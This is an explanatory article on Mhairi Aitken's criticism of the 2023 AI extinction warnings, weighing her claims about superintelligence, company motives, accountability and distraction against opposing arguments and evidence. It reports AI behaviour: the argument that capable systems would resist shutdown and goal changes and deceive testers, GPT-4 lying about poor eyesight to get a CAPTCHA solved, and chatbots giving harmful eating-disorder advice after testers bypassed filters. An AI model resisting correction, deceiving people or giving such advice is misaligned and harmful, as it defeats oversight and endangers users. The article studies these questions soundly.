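# Mhairi Aitken's criticism of AI extinction warnings

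## Who Mhairi Aitken is and what the 2023 extinction warnings said

Mhairi Aitken is a sociologist who studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people, and who often comments on AI in the British press and on air. Since 2023 she has argued that warnings of human extinction from AI are unrealistic, serve large technology companies, and draw attention from the damage AI systems already do through biased decisions, misinformation or unsafe advice. The warnings came out between March and May 2023, and hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed the best known of them.

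Aitken came to AI by way of health records. From 2009 to 2018, according to an undated profile by the Alan Turing Institute, she was a research fellow at the University of Edinburgh, looking at the social and ethical questions that come up when researchers work with large collections of health data. Much of this was public engagement, which means involving people outside research and industry in discussing and shaping a technology. Aitken held engagement posts at two Scottish and UK health-data programmes and was lead author of an international consensus statement on how to do such work well. A job at Newcastle University followed, on a publicly funded project about machine learning in banking. (Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions or decisions.)

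In both jobs, the technology was already in use or close to it, and its effects depended heavily on what an organisation chose to do with it. Aitken talks about AI in general the same way. In a 2023 interview, Research Live's *Mhairi Aitken in seven*, she called the making and use of AI "human, social processes" and said that nobody needs technical expertise to join the discussion about them.

Aitken then moved to the Turing, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and was an ethics fellow in its Public Policy Programme when the 2023 warnings appeared. The University of Glasgow's profile *Mhairi Aitken* (2025) gives her title as Senior Ethics Fellow. By then she led the institute's research on children and AI and also worked on data justice, the ethics of generative AI and new regulation. Many web pages still list the Turing post, which is out of date. In April 2026 The Independent's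 *Should parents worry about their children using AI?* (2026) described her as a former Turing staff member and as co-founder and director of Our AI Collective. She was also still a visiting senior lecturer at Queen Mary University of London.

Our AI Collective, which dates from 2025, is a Scottish community interest company, a legal form for businesses that exist to benefit a community. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Our AI Collective*, an entry in a directory of UK research bodies, describes a programme of education, research and public participation. One of the listed aims is to "question narratives of technological inevitability". Another co-founder and director, Steph Wright, helped develop and deliver Scotland's national AI strategy, according to the author's note to Wright's *AI and Women in Scotland's Future*.

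Thinking Digital's *Mhairi Aitken*, a speaker's page for a technology conference, lists appearances on BBC Two's *Politics Live*, Radio 4's *Today* programme and LBC, as well as regular shows at the Edinburgh Fringe and sets in stand-up comedy clubs. Aitken's talk at the conference was titled "What We're Getting Wrong About the Real Threats of AI". Aitken's criticism of extinction warnings has reached the public largely through quotes to reporters, interviews and talks, which have room for a claim and a reason or two but seldom for a full argument.

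### Three warnings in ten weeks

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that became known as the pause letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and machine minds that might one day replace people. Thousands signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no major laboratory paused.

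Then, at the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google. He had spent decades working on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI, and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. Hinton said he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it affected Google. Newspapers worldwide ran the story, and many called him a "godfather" of the field.

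The third warning drew Aitken's best-known reply. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence text, the extinction statement. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers deliberately kept it short. On the page that hosts the text, Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they explain that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up that discussion and show experts who took such risks seriously how many others did too.

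The accompanying release, Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), lists among the signatories the chief executives of three leading laboratories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), three Turing Award winners, including Hinton and Bengio, and writers of the standard AI textbooks. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, as did specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology and a former president of Estonia. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, put the total at more than 350 and singled out the former defence secretary Des Browne.

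Aitken's complaint is partly about companies, and 21 of the first fifty names on the Center's page are listed with a post at a technology company. Most of the other 29 are listed with a university or research institute. The famous names come first, so these fifty are not a fair sample of the whole list, but they are the ones reporters were likely to use. Hinton, who is listed first, had left an industry job four weeks earlier.

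The press release also calls for action on the harms people already feel from AI. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, names misuse, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks to address at the same time as the larger risk of extinction. None of this is in the statement itself, and it was rarely reported alongside it. The Herald, for example, included the statement but left these points out.

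The Herald reported that in the week before the statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". An existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### The reasoning behind the statement

The statement is a single sentence that gives no argument, date, probability or account of how extinction would happen, so people could sign it for different reasons. One signatory might fear that terrorists would use AI to design a virus, while another might fear that people would lose control of the AI. Aitken mainly disputes the second fear, so the case for it matters most here.

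In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) reduces the argument to two premises, one about what AI systems will be able to do and one about what they will aim at. He openly favours the argument.

The first claim, about ability, is that engineers can build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking that would decide a contest for control, and that they may do so fairly soon. Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Häggström thinks it is possible because evolution arrived at the human brain by a crude local search, and it would be bizarre if that search had found the best possible design. The timing is less certain. A much-cited 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra had a median of about thirty years, with a very wide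 spread. By 2024, Häggström writes, a forecast of less than ten years was becoming the consensus in and around the leading laboratories. Progress could also accelerate, because once AI systems can do AI research as well as people can, each generation may help to build the next.

The premise about aims is that such a system could end up with goals its makers did not intend. Intelligence alone does not prevent this, because a system can be extremely good at reaching goals that are worthless or harmful from a human point of view. This idea is called the orthogonality thesis. Another idea, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate steps are useful for almost any goal. A system achieves nothing once it is switched off, so a capable system with nearly any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. It also has reasons to gather resources and to keep its goals from being changed. It would endanger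 people without malice, because they stood in its way or because it had a use for the things they live on.

Häggström argues that a chatbot could do harm even though it only produces text, because text can persuade or deceive people into acting for it. In a test before GPT-4's release, the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Häggström calls such cases isolated and relatively harmless. The concern is that a more capable model would deceive people systematically, in pursuit of a goal that nobody could see.

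That possibility is also why the signatories wanted to begin early. A system might behave well in tests while it was too weak to get its way, so passing them would not prove much, and the first unmistakable failure might come too late to correct. Hendrycks made the point in more everyday terms in the press release, saying that hardly anyone in public life was thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and that institutions have to be in place before an emergency. Häggström judged that, as of mid-2024, nobody had presented a convincing plan for making sure that a superintelligent system had the right goals.

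None of this is proof, and Häggström concedes that the premise about goals is unproven. The argument doesn't need proof, because if the chance of extinction is more than negligible and safeguards take years to build, there is a case for starting now, even for somebody who thinks extinction unlikely. It won't persuade a reader who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or so remote that preparing for it today would be wasted effort, so the argument depends heavily on the premise about ability.

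### AI ethics and AI safety

The dispute over the statement was partly between two research fields, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics deals mainly with present harms and with fairness, accountability and power, such as whether a hiring system scores women lower, who loses privacy when a company trains a model, and how much energy the training uses. AI safety deals mainly with keeping very capable systems under control and preventing catastrophe. Outsiders can easily miss the difference. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI, said in a talk in November 2022 that only months earlier he had thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python.

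Häggström, who quotes the talk, thinks the joke is overdone but partly true. He says the fields differ mostly in emphasis, and that work on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, has made their overlap clearer. A model that makes up a confident answer is a problem both for researchers who worry about misinformation this year and for those who worry about deceptive systems ten years from now. Häggström would also drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term", since many safety researchers expect the events they fear within a decade.

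When people disagree, it is often about which risks are more serious. Hinton has said that the prospect of digital intelligence replacing humans as the leading intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that these are happening now and need urgent attention. A researcher in AI ethics could agree that bias and discrimination are current and urgent problems but reject his ranking.

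Some people work in both fields. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom the Herald introduced as a philosopher specialising in the ethics of AI, signed the statement. The Center's page lists Kasirzadeh's affiliations as the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, where Aitken was then an ethics fellow. Marian Rogers Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, also signed, so experts in AI ethics disagreed about the extinction statement.

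Many people in the field objected to the warnings, and Aitken was one of several critics journalists turned to that year. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who had audited commercial facial-recognition software, urged attention to systems already in use. An editorial in Nature that June argued that talk of an all-powerful machine feeds a race between nations, which benefits technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also said such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Aitken had challenged the premise about AI's abilities, telling *The Times* that the story of superintelligent AI was compelling because films had made it familiar, but that it was false.

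## Aitken's argument about superintelligence, company motives and accountability

Aitken set out most of the argument in three paragraphs for Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a page for reporters on which ten academics commented on the extinction statement. She argues that superintelligence is a film plot and that real AI systems are "computer programmes that do what they are programmed to do", so the people and organisations that design, build and deploy them must be accountable for the results.

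Aitken said that big technology companies increasingly tell this story anyway. She thinks it is "a distraction technique" that draws attention away from the companies' own decisions and towards machines that nobody has built, though some people attribute it to what the companies know about coming advances. She called the distraction very dangerous because governments were drafting AI rules at the time, and she wanted those rules to deal with existing risks.

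She made the case again that June, in an interview with the Mirror and an essay for New Scientist. In the essay, she wrote that the claims were scary, "but not because they are true". She worried about their effect on public discussion of how to develop AI responsibly.

The fullest version is in an undated interview from about the same time on the website of ML Conference, an event for machine-learning developers. The interviewer asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, would ever be possible. Aitken said no, and that AGI "belongs in the realm of sci-fi", which is a much stronger claim than saying it is a long way off.

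Aitken made the same argument about companies again in *AI companions are not your child's friend*, an opinion piece published in the Financial Times in autumn 2025. She wrote that the harm chatbots do to children follows from how companies design them, and that governments can't leave those companies to regulate themselves. The piece does not mention superintelligence, so it neither repeats nor takes back what she said about it in 2023.

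Someone can share Aitken's suspicion of AI companies' motives and still disagree with her about superintelligence. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT who also wrote for the Science Media Centre, knew of no compelling reason why a computer could not do everything a human brain can, and thought it prudent to treat AI as a threat to human existence. But he also told readers to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading" when technology leaders ask for regulation.

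### Programmed and learned behaviour

A story can be true even if people know it well from films, and films about deadly viruses did not make COVID-19 any less likely. The claim that AI only does what people program it to do matters much more. If it is right, a system can't pick up a goal its makers never gave it, and one of the two premises in the case for the extinction statement is false.

The claim fits ordinary software. A programmer at a bank writes a rule that refuses a payment when the account is empty, and the program applies it. To build a chatbot, developers instead choose text and write a training procedure that gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next word. In later rounds they reward the kinds of answer they want, and the procedure adjusts the numbers again. Nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to answer a question,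 and researchers can so far work out only a small part of those rules from the numbers.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander contrasts a formula for deciding parole, which can't even attempt chess, with a learning algorithm, which can take up new games. When DeepMind set AlphaZero, its AI for the board game Go, to learn chess, it reached world-champion level within a day, and then did the same in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its programmers had given it the rules and a way to learn by playing against itself, but no strategy. In Aitken's favor, Alexander also notes that AlphaZero could not have learned to invent rockets, because that is not a game it can play against itself while watching for mistakes.

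"What they are programmed to do" can mean that a computer carries out its instructions, which is true but would be just as true of a system that had escaped everyone's control. It can also mean that a system behaves as its developers intended, which is often false. In the ML Conference interview, Aitken herself describes systems in policing, immigration and housing that discriminate because they learned from biased data, which can happen without any line of code that tells the system to discriminate.

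None of this shows that a model has intentions, and some well-known stories about scheming machines are less striking when examined closely. One of Häggström's examples was the test in which GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), the model lost track of the task halfway through, and the human testers reminded it that the worker knew how to solve such puzzles. The excuse itself was statistically likely, since the internet is full of accounts of people with impaired vision struggling with CAPTCHAs. That is a good reason not to attribute cunning to the model, but the excuse still worked, and nobody at OpenAI had programmed it.

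Aitken rules out AGI mainly because she doesn't believe that a computer program will ever develop intentions or a sense of itself: "We're not going to get to consciousness through statistics." This objection applies to some academic writing on existential risk, which defines dangerous AI as AI that has become self-aware. But Häggström's version of the argument depends only on a system being extremely good at reaching goals, whether or not it feels anything.

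In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so it is debatable whether humans are more intelligent in every respect. That debate makes no difference to the chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow it.

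Experts still disagree about whether anyone can build such a system. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* sets out the common industry argument that AGI should arrive by 2030 or sooner, because models get more capable as developers add training data, parameters and computing power and improve their algorithms and tools. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport counters that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that bigger language models won't be nearly enough. He shares most of Aitken's scepticism but doesn't say "never", as she does.

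Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that existing AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios also reports recent examples of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acting autonomously and maliciously.

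Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning who commented alongside Aitken in 2023, thought AGI would probably arrive eventually but was not imminent. He considered chatbots' inability to plan reliably for complex tasks one of their most serious weaknesses. AI agents have since become far better at long, complicated tasks, so the claim that AGI is science fiction is harder to defend in late 2026 than it was when Aitken made it.

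Her claim that she has seen no compelling evidence is better supported. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk. They found 188 separate articles and discarded those that barely dealt with the subject. At least two of the three reviewers closely read each of the remaining 81. They report a fragmented debate with "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", speculative calculations of tipping points, and little about companies, infrastructure or politics.

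However, they acknowledge that much of the debate happens in books and blogs. By keeping to peer-reviewed articles, they left out some of the best-known arguments for the risk. They also hold that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. Their review is a fair criticism of confident forecasts of doom, but it would apply equally to a confident forecast that AGI will never come.

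### What companies gain from the warnings

Aitken argues that companies advertise their products as a danger to humanity because this shifts attention from the company to the machine. In her account, the warnings also make AI seem harder to understand than it is, so people without technical training feel unqualified to discuss it and leave the subject to experts, many of whom work for the companies. Governments that take the warnings seriously then turn to the same experts for advice. In the ML Conference interview, Aitken pointed to Sam Altman's 2023 tour of Europe, on which he spoke to regulators and governments, and said that voices like his were beginning to influence policy.

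Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do the reverse, playing up a possible future danger so that proven dangers look small and the companies seem to be the only ones who can control what they have made.

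Much of the evidence is about timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken the Act.

This shows that the companies may have benefited, not that they planned it, and Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement unlikely. The article also wrongly attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it, and the mistake makes the warning look more like a company product than it was. The warnings also did not spare the companies all regulation, since the AI Act that became law in 2024 gives developers of the most powerful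 general-purpose models extra duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks. AlgorithmWatch, which published the article, had itself said in a September 2025 position paper that it took both long-term and current risks seriously.

Many of the people who give such warnings have no AI company to protect, and some want to ban superintelligence, which seems unlikely to serve the companies trying to build it. Browne (2026), the former British defence secretary who signed the extinction statement, now argues for a ban on the ground that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control. UnHerd (2026) reports that in September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would have the government prohibit the development of superintelligence. At about the same time, an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic to warn of the danger.

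Even a signature from outside the industry is weak evidence of conviction, though. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after it came out he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he expected people to see any new security risks coming long before they arrived. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a broader version of Aitken's charge, arguing that talk of superintelligence serves mainly as "a strategy for power" and only secondarily as a warning. The essay traces the idea to Cold War strategists and early theories of computing in the 1950s, so today's companies did not invent it, even if they have found a use for it.

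Some of those most worried about extinction make the opposite accusation against the companies. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian in May 2024 that big technology firms had distracted the world from existential risk, and he too compared them to the tobacco industry. Both accusations could be partly true, since a company might talk about extinction when it wants to seem important and play down the risk when a government proposes binding limits. A motive is only a reason to check a claim carefully, since a company can profit from a true warning, as vaccine makers do from warnings about flu.

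### Who answers for what AI does

The phrase "risk of extinction from AI" refers to a technology but not to any person or company. Aitken told Research Live that such talk suggests AI "could somehow be accountable for its actions". A court can't fine a language model, but people decided to train it, judged how much testing was enough and put it on sale. Aitken also holds companies accountable for how they make these systems, citing outsourced workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour identifying harmful content to train AI models.

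This moral claim doesn't depend on the factual one about programming, and it is stronger without it. If developers were responsible only for behaviour they had programmed, a company could escape blame by showing that its model had learned the behaviour from data. Responsibility is usually broader than that. A drug company may have to pay for a side effect it never intended, and developers can likewise be responsible for deciding to release a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

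People who warn of catastrophe can also want to hold developers accountable. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that Bareis and colleagues criticise as alarmist. By their own account, the bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. OpenAI opposed it, although Altman had signed the extinction statement, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Aitken could fairly cite OpenAI's conduct as support for her view of the companies. But the Center for AI Safety, which issued the statement, was trying to put more responsibility on developers, as Aitken also wants.

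California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. These laws put obligations on named companies, but they were written to address disasters and do not help a tenant whom a biased system has turned down.

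One of the present harms Aitken raised in 2023 was chatbot advice to people with eating disorders. Tessa best matches this description. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered the chatbot while it was closing its staffed helpline. On 30 May 2023, the day the extinction statement came out, the charity announced that it had taken Tessa down, after an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder reported that the chatbot had advised her to count calories and lose weight.

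Unlike ChatGPT, Tessa gave replies that researchers had written in advance. A company called Cass ran the software and later added a feature that could generate new answers. The charity said nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved. Cass's chief executive said the contract covered the change.

Tessa matched Aitken's description of AI almost perfectly while its replies were scripted. The trouble came after Cass added a part that did not match it. Aitken's question about accountability still has an answer, because Cass changed the product, the charity offered it to people who were ill, and neither caught the problem before a user did.

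Fewer parties could be held accountable for ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI both trains the model and runs the service. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety programme, describes 2025 tests in which ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 43% of researchers' questions about mental health, eating disorders, alcohol and drugs. Testers could get past the safety filters by saying that the question was for a friend or a presentation. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a new method for answering such prompts safely, but in a further test 53% of its responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% for the older model.

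OpenAI almost certainly did not intend that result, but it chose the method and the release date. In her Financial Times piece, Aitken mentions parents who blame chatbots for their children's suicides and have sued OpenAI and Character.ai. Such cases raise the question of how accountable a company is for words that its model learned to produce and no employee wrote.

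## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

When Aitken called extinction talk "a distraction technique", she was describing what technology companies want from it. The distraction claim is a separate claim that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources that go to present harms. This could happen without anybody intending it, and it might not happen even if a company wanted it to. Aitken made the distraction claim too, writing in her New Scientist essay that the warnings were "significantly reshaping and redirecting conversations" about AI.

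The claim is causal, so testing it requires comparing what happened after the spring of 2023 with what would have happened if ChatGPT had still come out but nobody had warned of extinction. We can't observe what would have happened without the warnings. Heavy press coverage of extinction doesn't settle the matter. Neither does the neglect of biased software, because that neglect was also common before 2023.

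It also matters whose attention the warnings might draw away. The public might worry less about bias or misinformation. Foundations and researchers might move their money and time elsewhere. Ministers might leave present harms off the agenda when they hold a summit or set up an agency. Any of these could happen without the others.

Supporters of the claim often point out that attention is finite. Blake Richards and three co-writers argued in Noema in July 2023 that people and institutions can attend to only so much, and that they take cues from one another about what to attend to. That is true, but it doesn't show that attention to extinction risk comes at the expense of present harms. An hour that a minister spends on runaway AI might otherwise have gone to fisheries. The same minister might start asking about hiring software only because the extinction statement had put AI on the front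 pages. Attention to present harms could fall, rise or stay the same, and finding out which requires data.

### Public concern

The best data are on public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, others saw five about immediate risks or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep tone and political slant the same across the groups.

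Across the studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was too small to rule out chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

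The May study had one contrary result, in which people who had read about extinction rated how much immediate harms would matter 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right. But half of the people in the May study were British and everyone in the June study was American, so the June study did not retest the result in Britain, the country Aitken mostly talks about.

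Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of news, and an online panel is not a random sample of the public. Participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose which to address. Hoes described the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

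Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such messages have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have more reason to talk about present harms than to draw attention away from them.

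### Searches, grants and research

The evidence on money is older and more limited. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rely heavily on an analysis that Erich Grunewald made in late 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and acknowledges being closer to AI safety than to AI ethics. He begins by listing people who had called extinction talk a distraction, including Aitken, and complains that neither they nor their opponents had checked whether it was one.

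One of Grunewald's five strands of evidence is Google searches from January 2022 onwards. General interest in AI increases searches for both existential risk and topics such as algorithmic bias, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. Grunewald uses a model to try to remove that shared influence and estimate the remaining relationship between them, assuming that nothing else drives both.

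In this model, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies) in searches for existential risk lowered searches for copyright by 0.3 standard deviations. It raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, by the same amount. The estimate for the Alan Turing Institute, Aitken's employer at the time, was zero, and most of the others were hard to distinguish from zero. Grunewald admits that the model is wrong, because other things surely influence both kinds of search, and calls the evidence weak. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure of attention to AI's present harms, because copyright covers far more than AI.

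Several critics of extinction warnings, including Meredith Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster around the time the warnings were in the news, possibly because of the coverage. Reporters writing about extinction need someone who disagrees, which is how some of Aitken's own press appearances that summer came about.

Grants to organisations that work on present harms held up as well. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru and similarly critical of extinction talk, got $1.1 million from Ford over two years, a little more than its 2021 grant and over a shorter period. On 1 November ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, but they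 didn't set a deadline. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, though, and Grunewald claims only that the worst and fastest kinds of damage had not happened. The figures stop in 2023, and they can't show what these groups would have received if nobody had warned of extinction.

Public money did move towards AI safety. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak said that Britain had put £100 million into a new taskforce, and that this was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. A few weeks earlier, his government had quietly disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. The timing is not evidence that the taskforce's money came from the board's.

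Aitken's own work suggests that research on present harms was thriving. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote with eleven others, analysed 167 papers about the risks and harms of large AI models, the latest from October 2023, and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. It calls this research "expansive" but criticises governments for overlooking it. It says speculation about catastrophe took over at the UK's AI Safety Summit and in the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks on AI among rich democracies.

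### The British government's agenda

Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Aitken wanted it to put affected communities and civil society at the centre. More than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and the Open Rights Group, asked for much the same in an open letter to Sunak. According to Computer Weekly, they complained that the event was closed and "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, through algorithms that fire them or loan decisions based on their postcode.

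In the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the organisers chose to focus on two kinds of danger, misuse of the most capable models and loss of control over them. They said this was "not to minimise" misinformation, bias or job losses, which they thought existing international talks and each country's own policies could handle better. They also wanted a small discussion, with about 100 participants. Sunak told the public not to lose sleep over extinction yet, but justified the focus by pointing to how much damage it would do if it ever happened.

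This division of labour makes some sense, since a rogue system would threaten every country at once, while a national regulator can deal with a biased lender. But it only works if somebody else addresses present harms, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues accuse the Hiroshima process, one of the international efforts the organisers pointed to, of the same bias towards catastrophe.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the chairs' notes from the first day, covers eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what companies, governments and scientists should do. Grunewald counts three of the four risk roundtables as related to existential risk: misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, and loss of control. That count is slightly generous to the critics, because the misuse session also discussed cyberattacks that existing models already made a little easier. The fourth risk roundtable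 covered elections, crime, bias and inequality, and its participants called for ordinary citizens to have a say in how governments use AI. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told a UK parliamentary committee that the organisers saw bias and discrimination as "dimensions of safety".

So present harms got roughly a quarter of the time set aside for risks, and the people who suffer from them got few of the seats. This is the best evidence for the distraction claim. But that spring's warnings may still have brought bias more attention than it would otherwise have had, because without them there might have been no summit. In Washington that autumn, by contrast, President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers.

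The summit's organisers also promised that a new AI Safety Institute would look at both kinds of risk. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), lists four priorities for its first tests of AI models. One is loss of control, and another is the effect on society, including "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". The institute was created largely because of fear of extreme risks, yet it took on bias too, which is the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts.

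That lasted fifteen months, until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on "the most serious risks". Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which involves checking that organisations use AI safely and responsibly. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether any plan to address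 such harms remained.

Present harms lost ground here, but extinction warnings were probably not the main cause. The press release never mentions extinction. It covers national security, crime and economic growth, and the new team it announces is for criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which is a present harm. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, saw a turn towards defence. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language closely matched American calls to be less risk-averse about AI. In the same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris.

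Aitken's side can fairly reply that a government that ranks AI risks by their worst case will always put bias near the bottom, and that the extinction statement encouraged that sort of ranking. Kyle's letter also mentions that danger might come "from the models themselves". Still, a minister worried about terrorists and hackers could have dropped bias even without warnings about superintelligence.

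The government has continued to address both kinds of worry. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given as minister for AI, Narayan (2026) promised to take warnings from inside the AI companies extremely seriously. The first actions Narayan cited were against social harms, starting with a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. On the same day in October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out plans for cyber defence, incidents involving AI agents, and loss of control.

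### The argument laid out in steps

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, try to state the distraction claim as a formal argument. They reconstruct it from press articles and blog posts and don't attribute all of it to any one critic. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.

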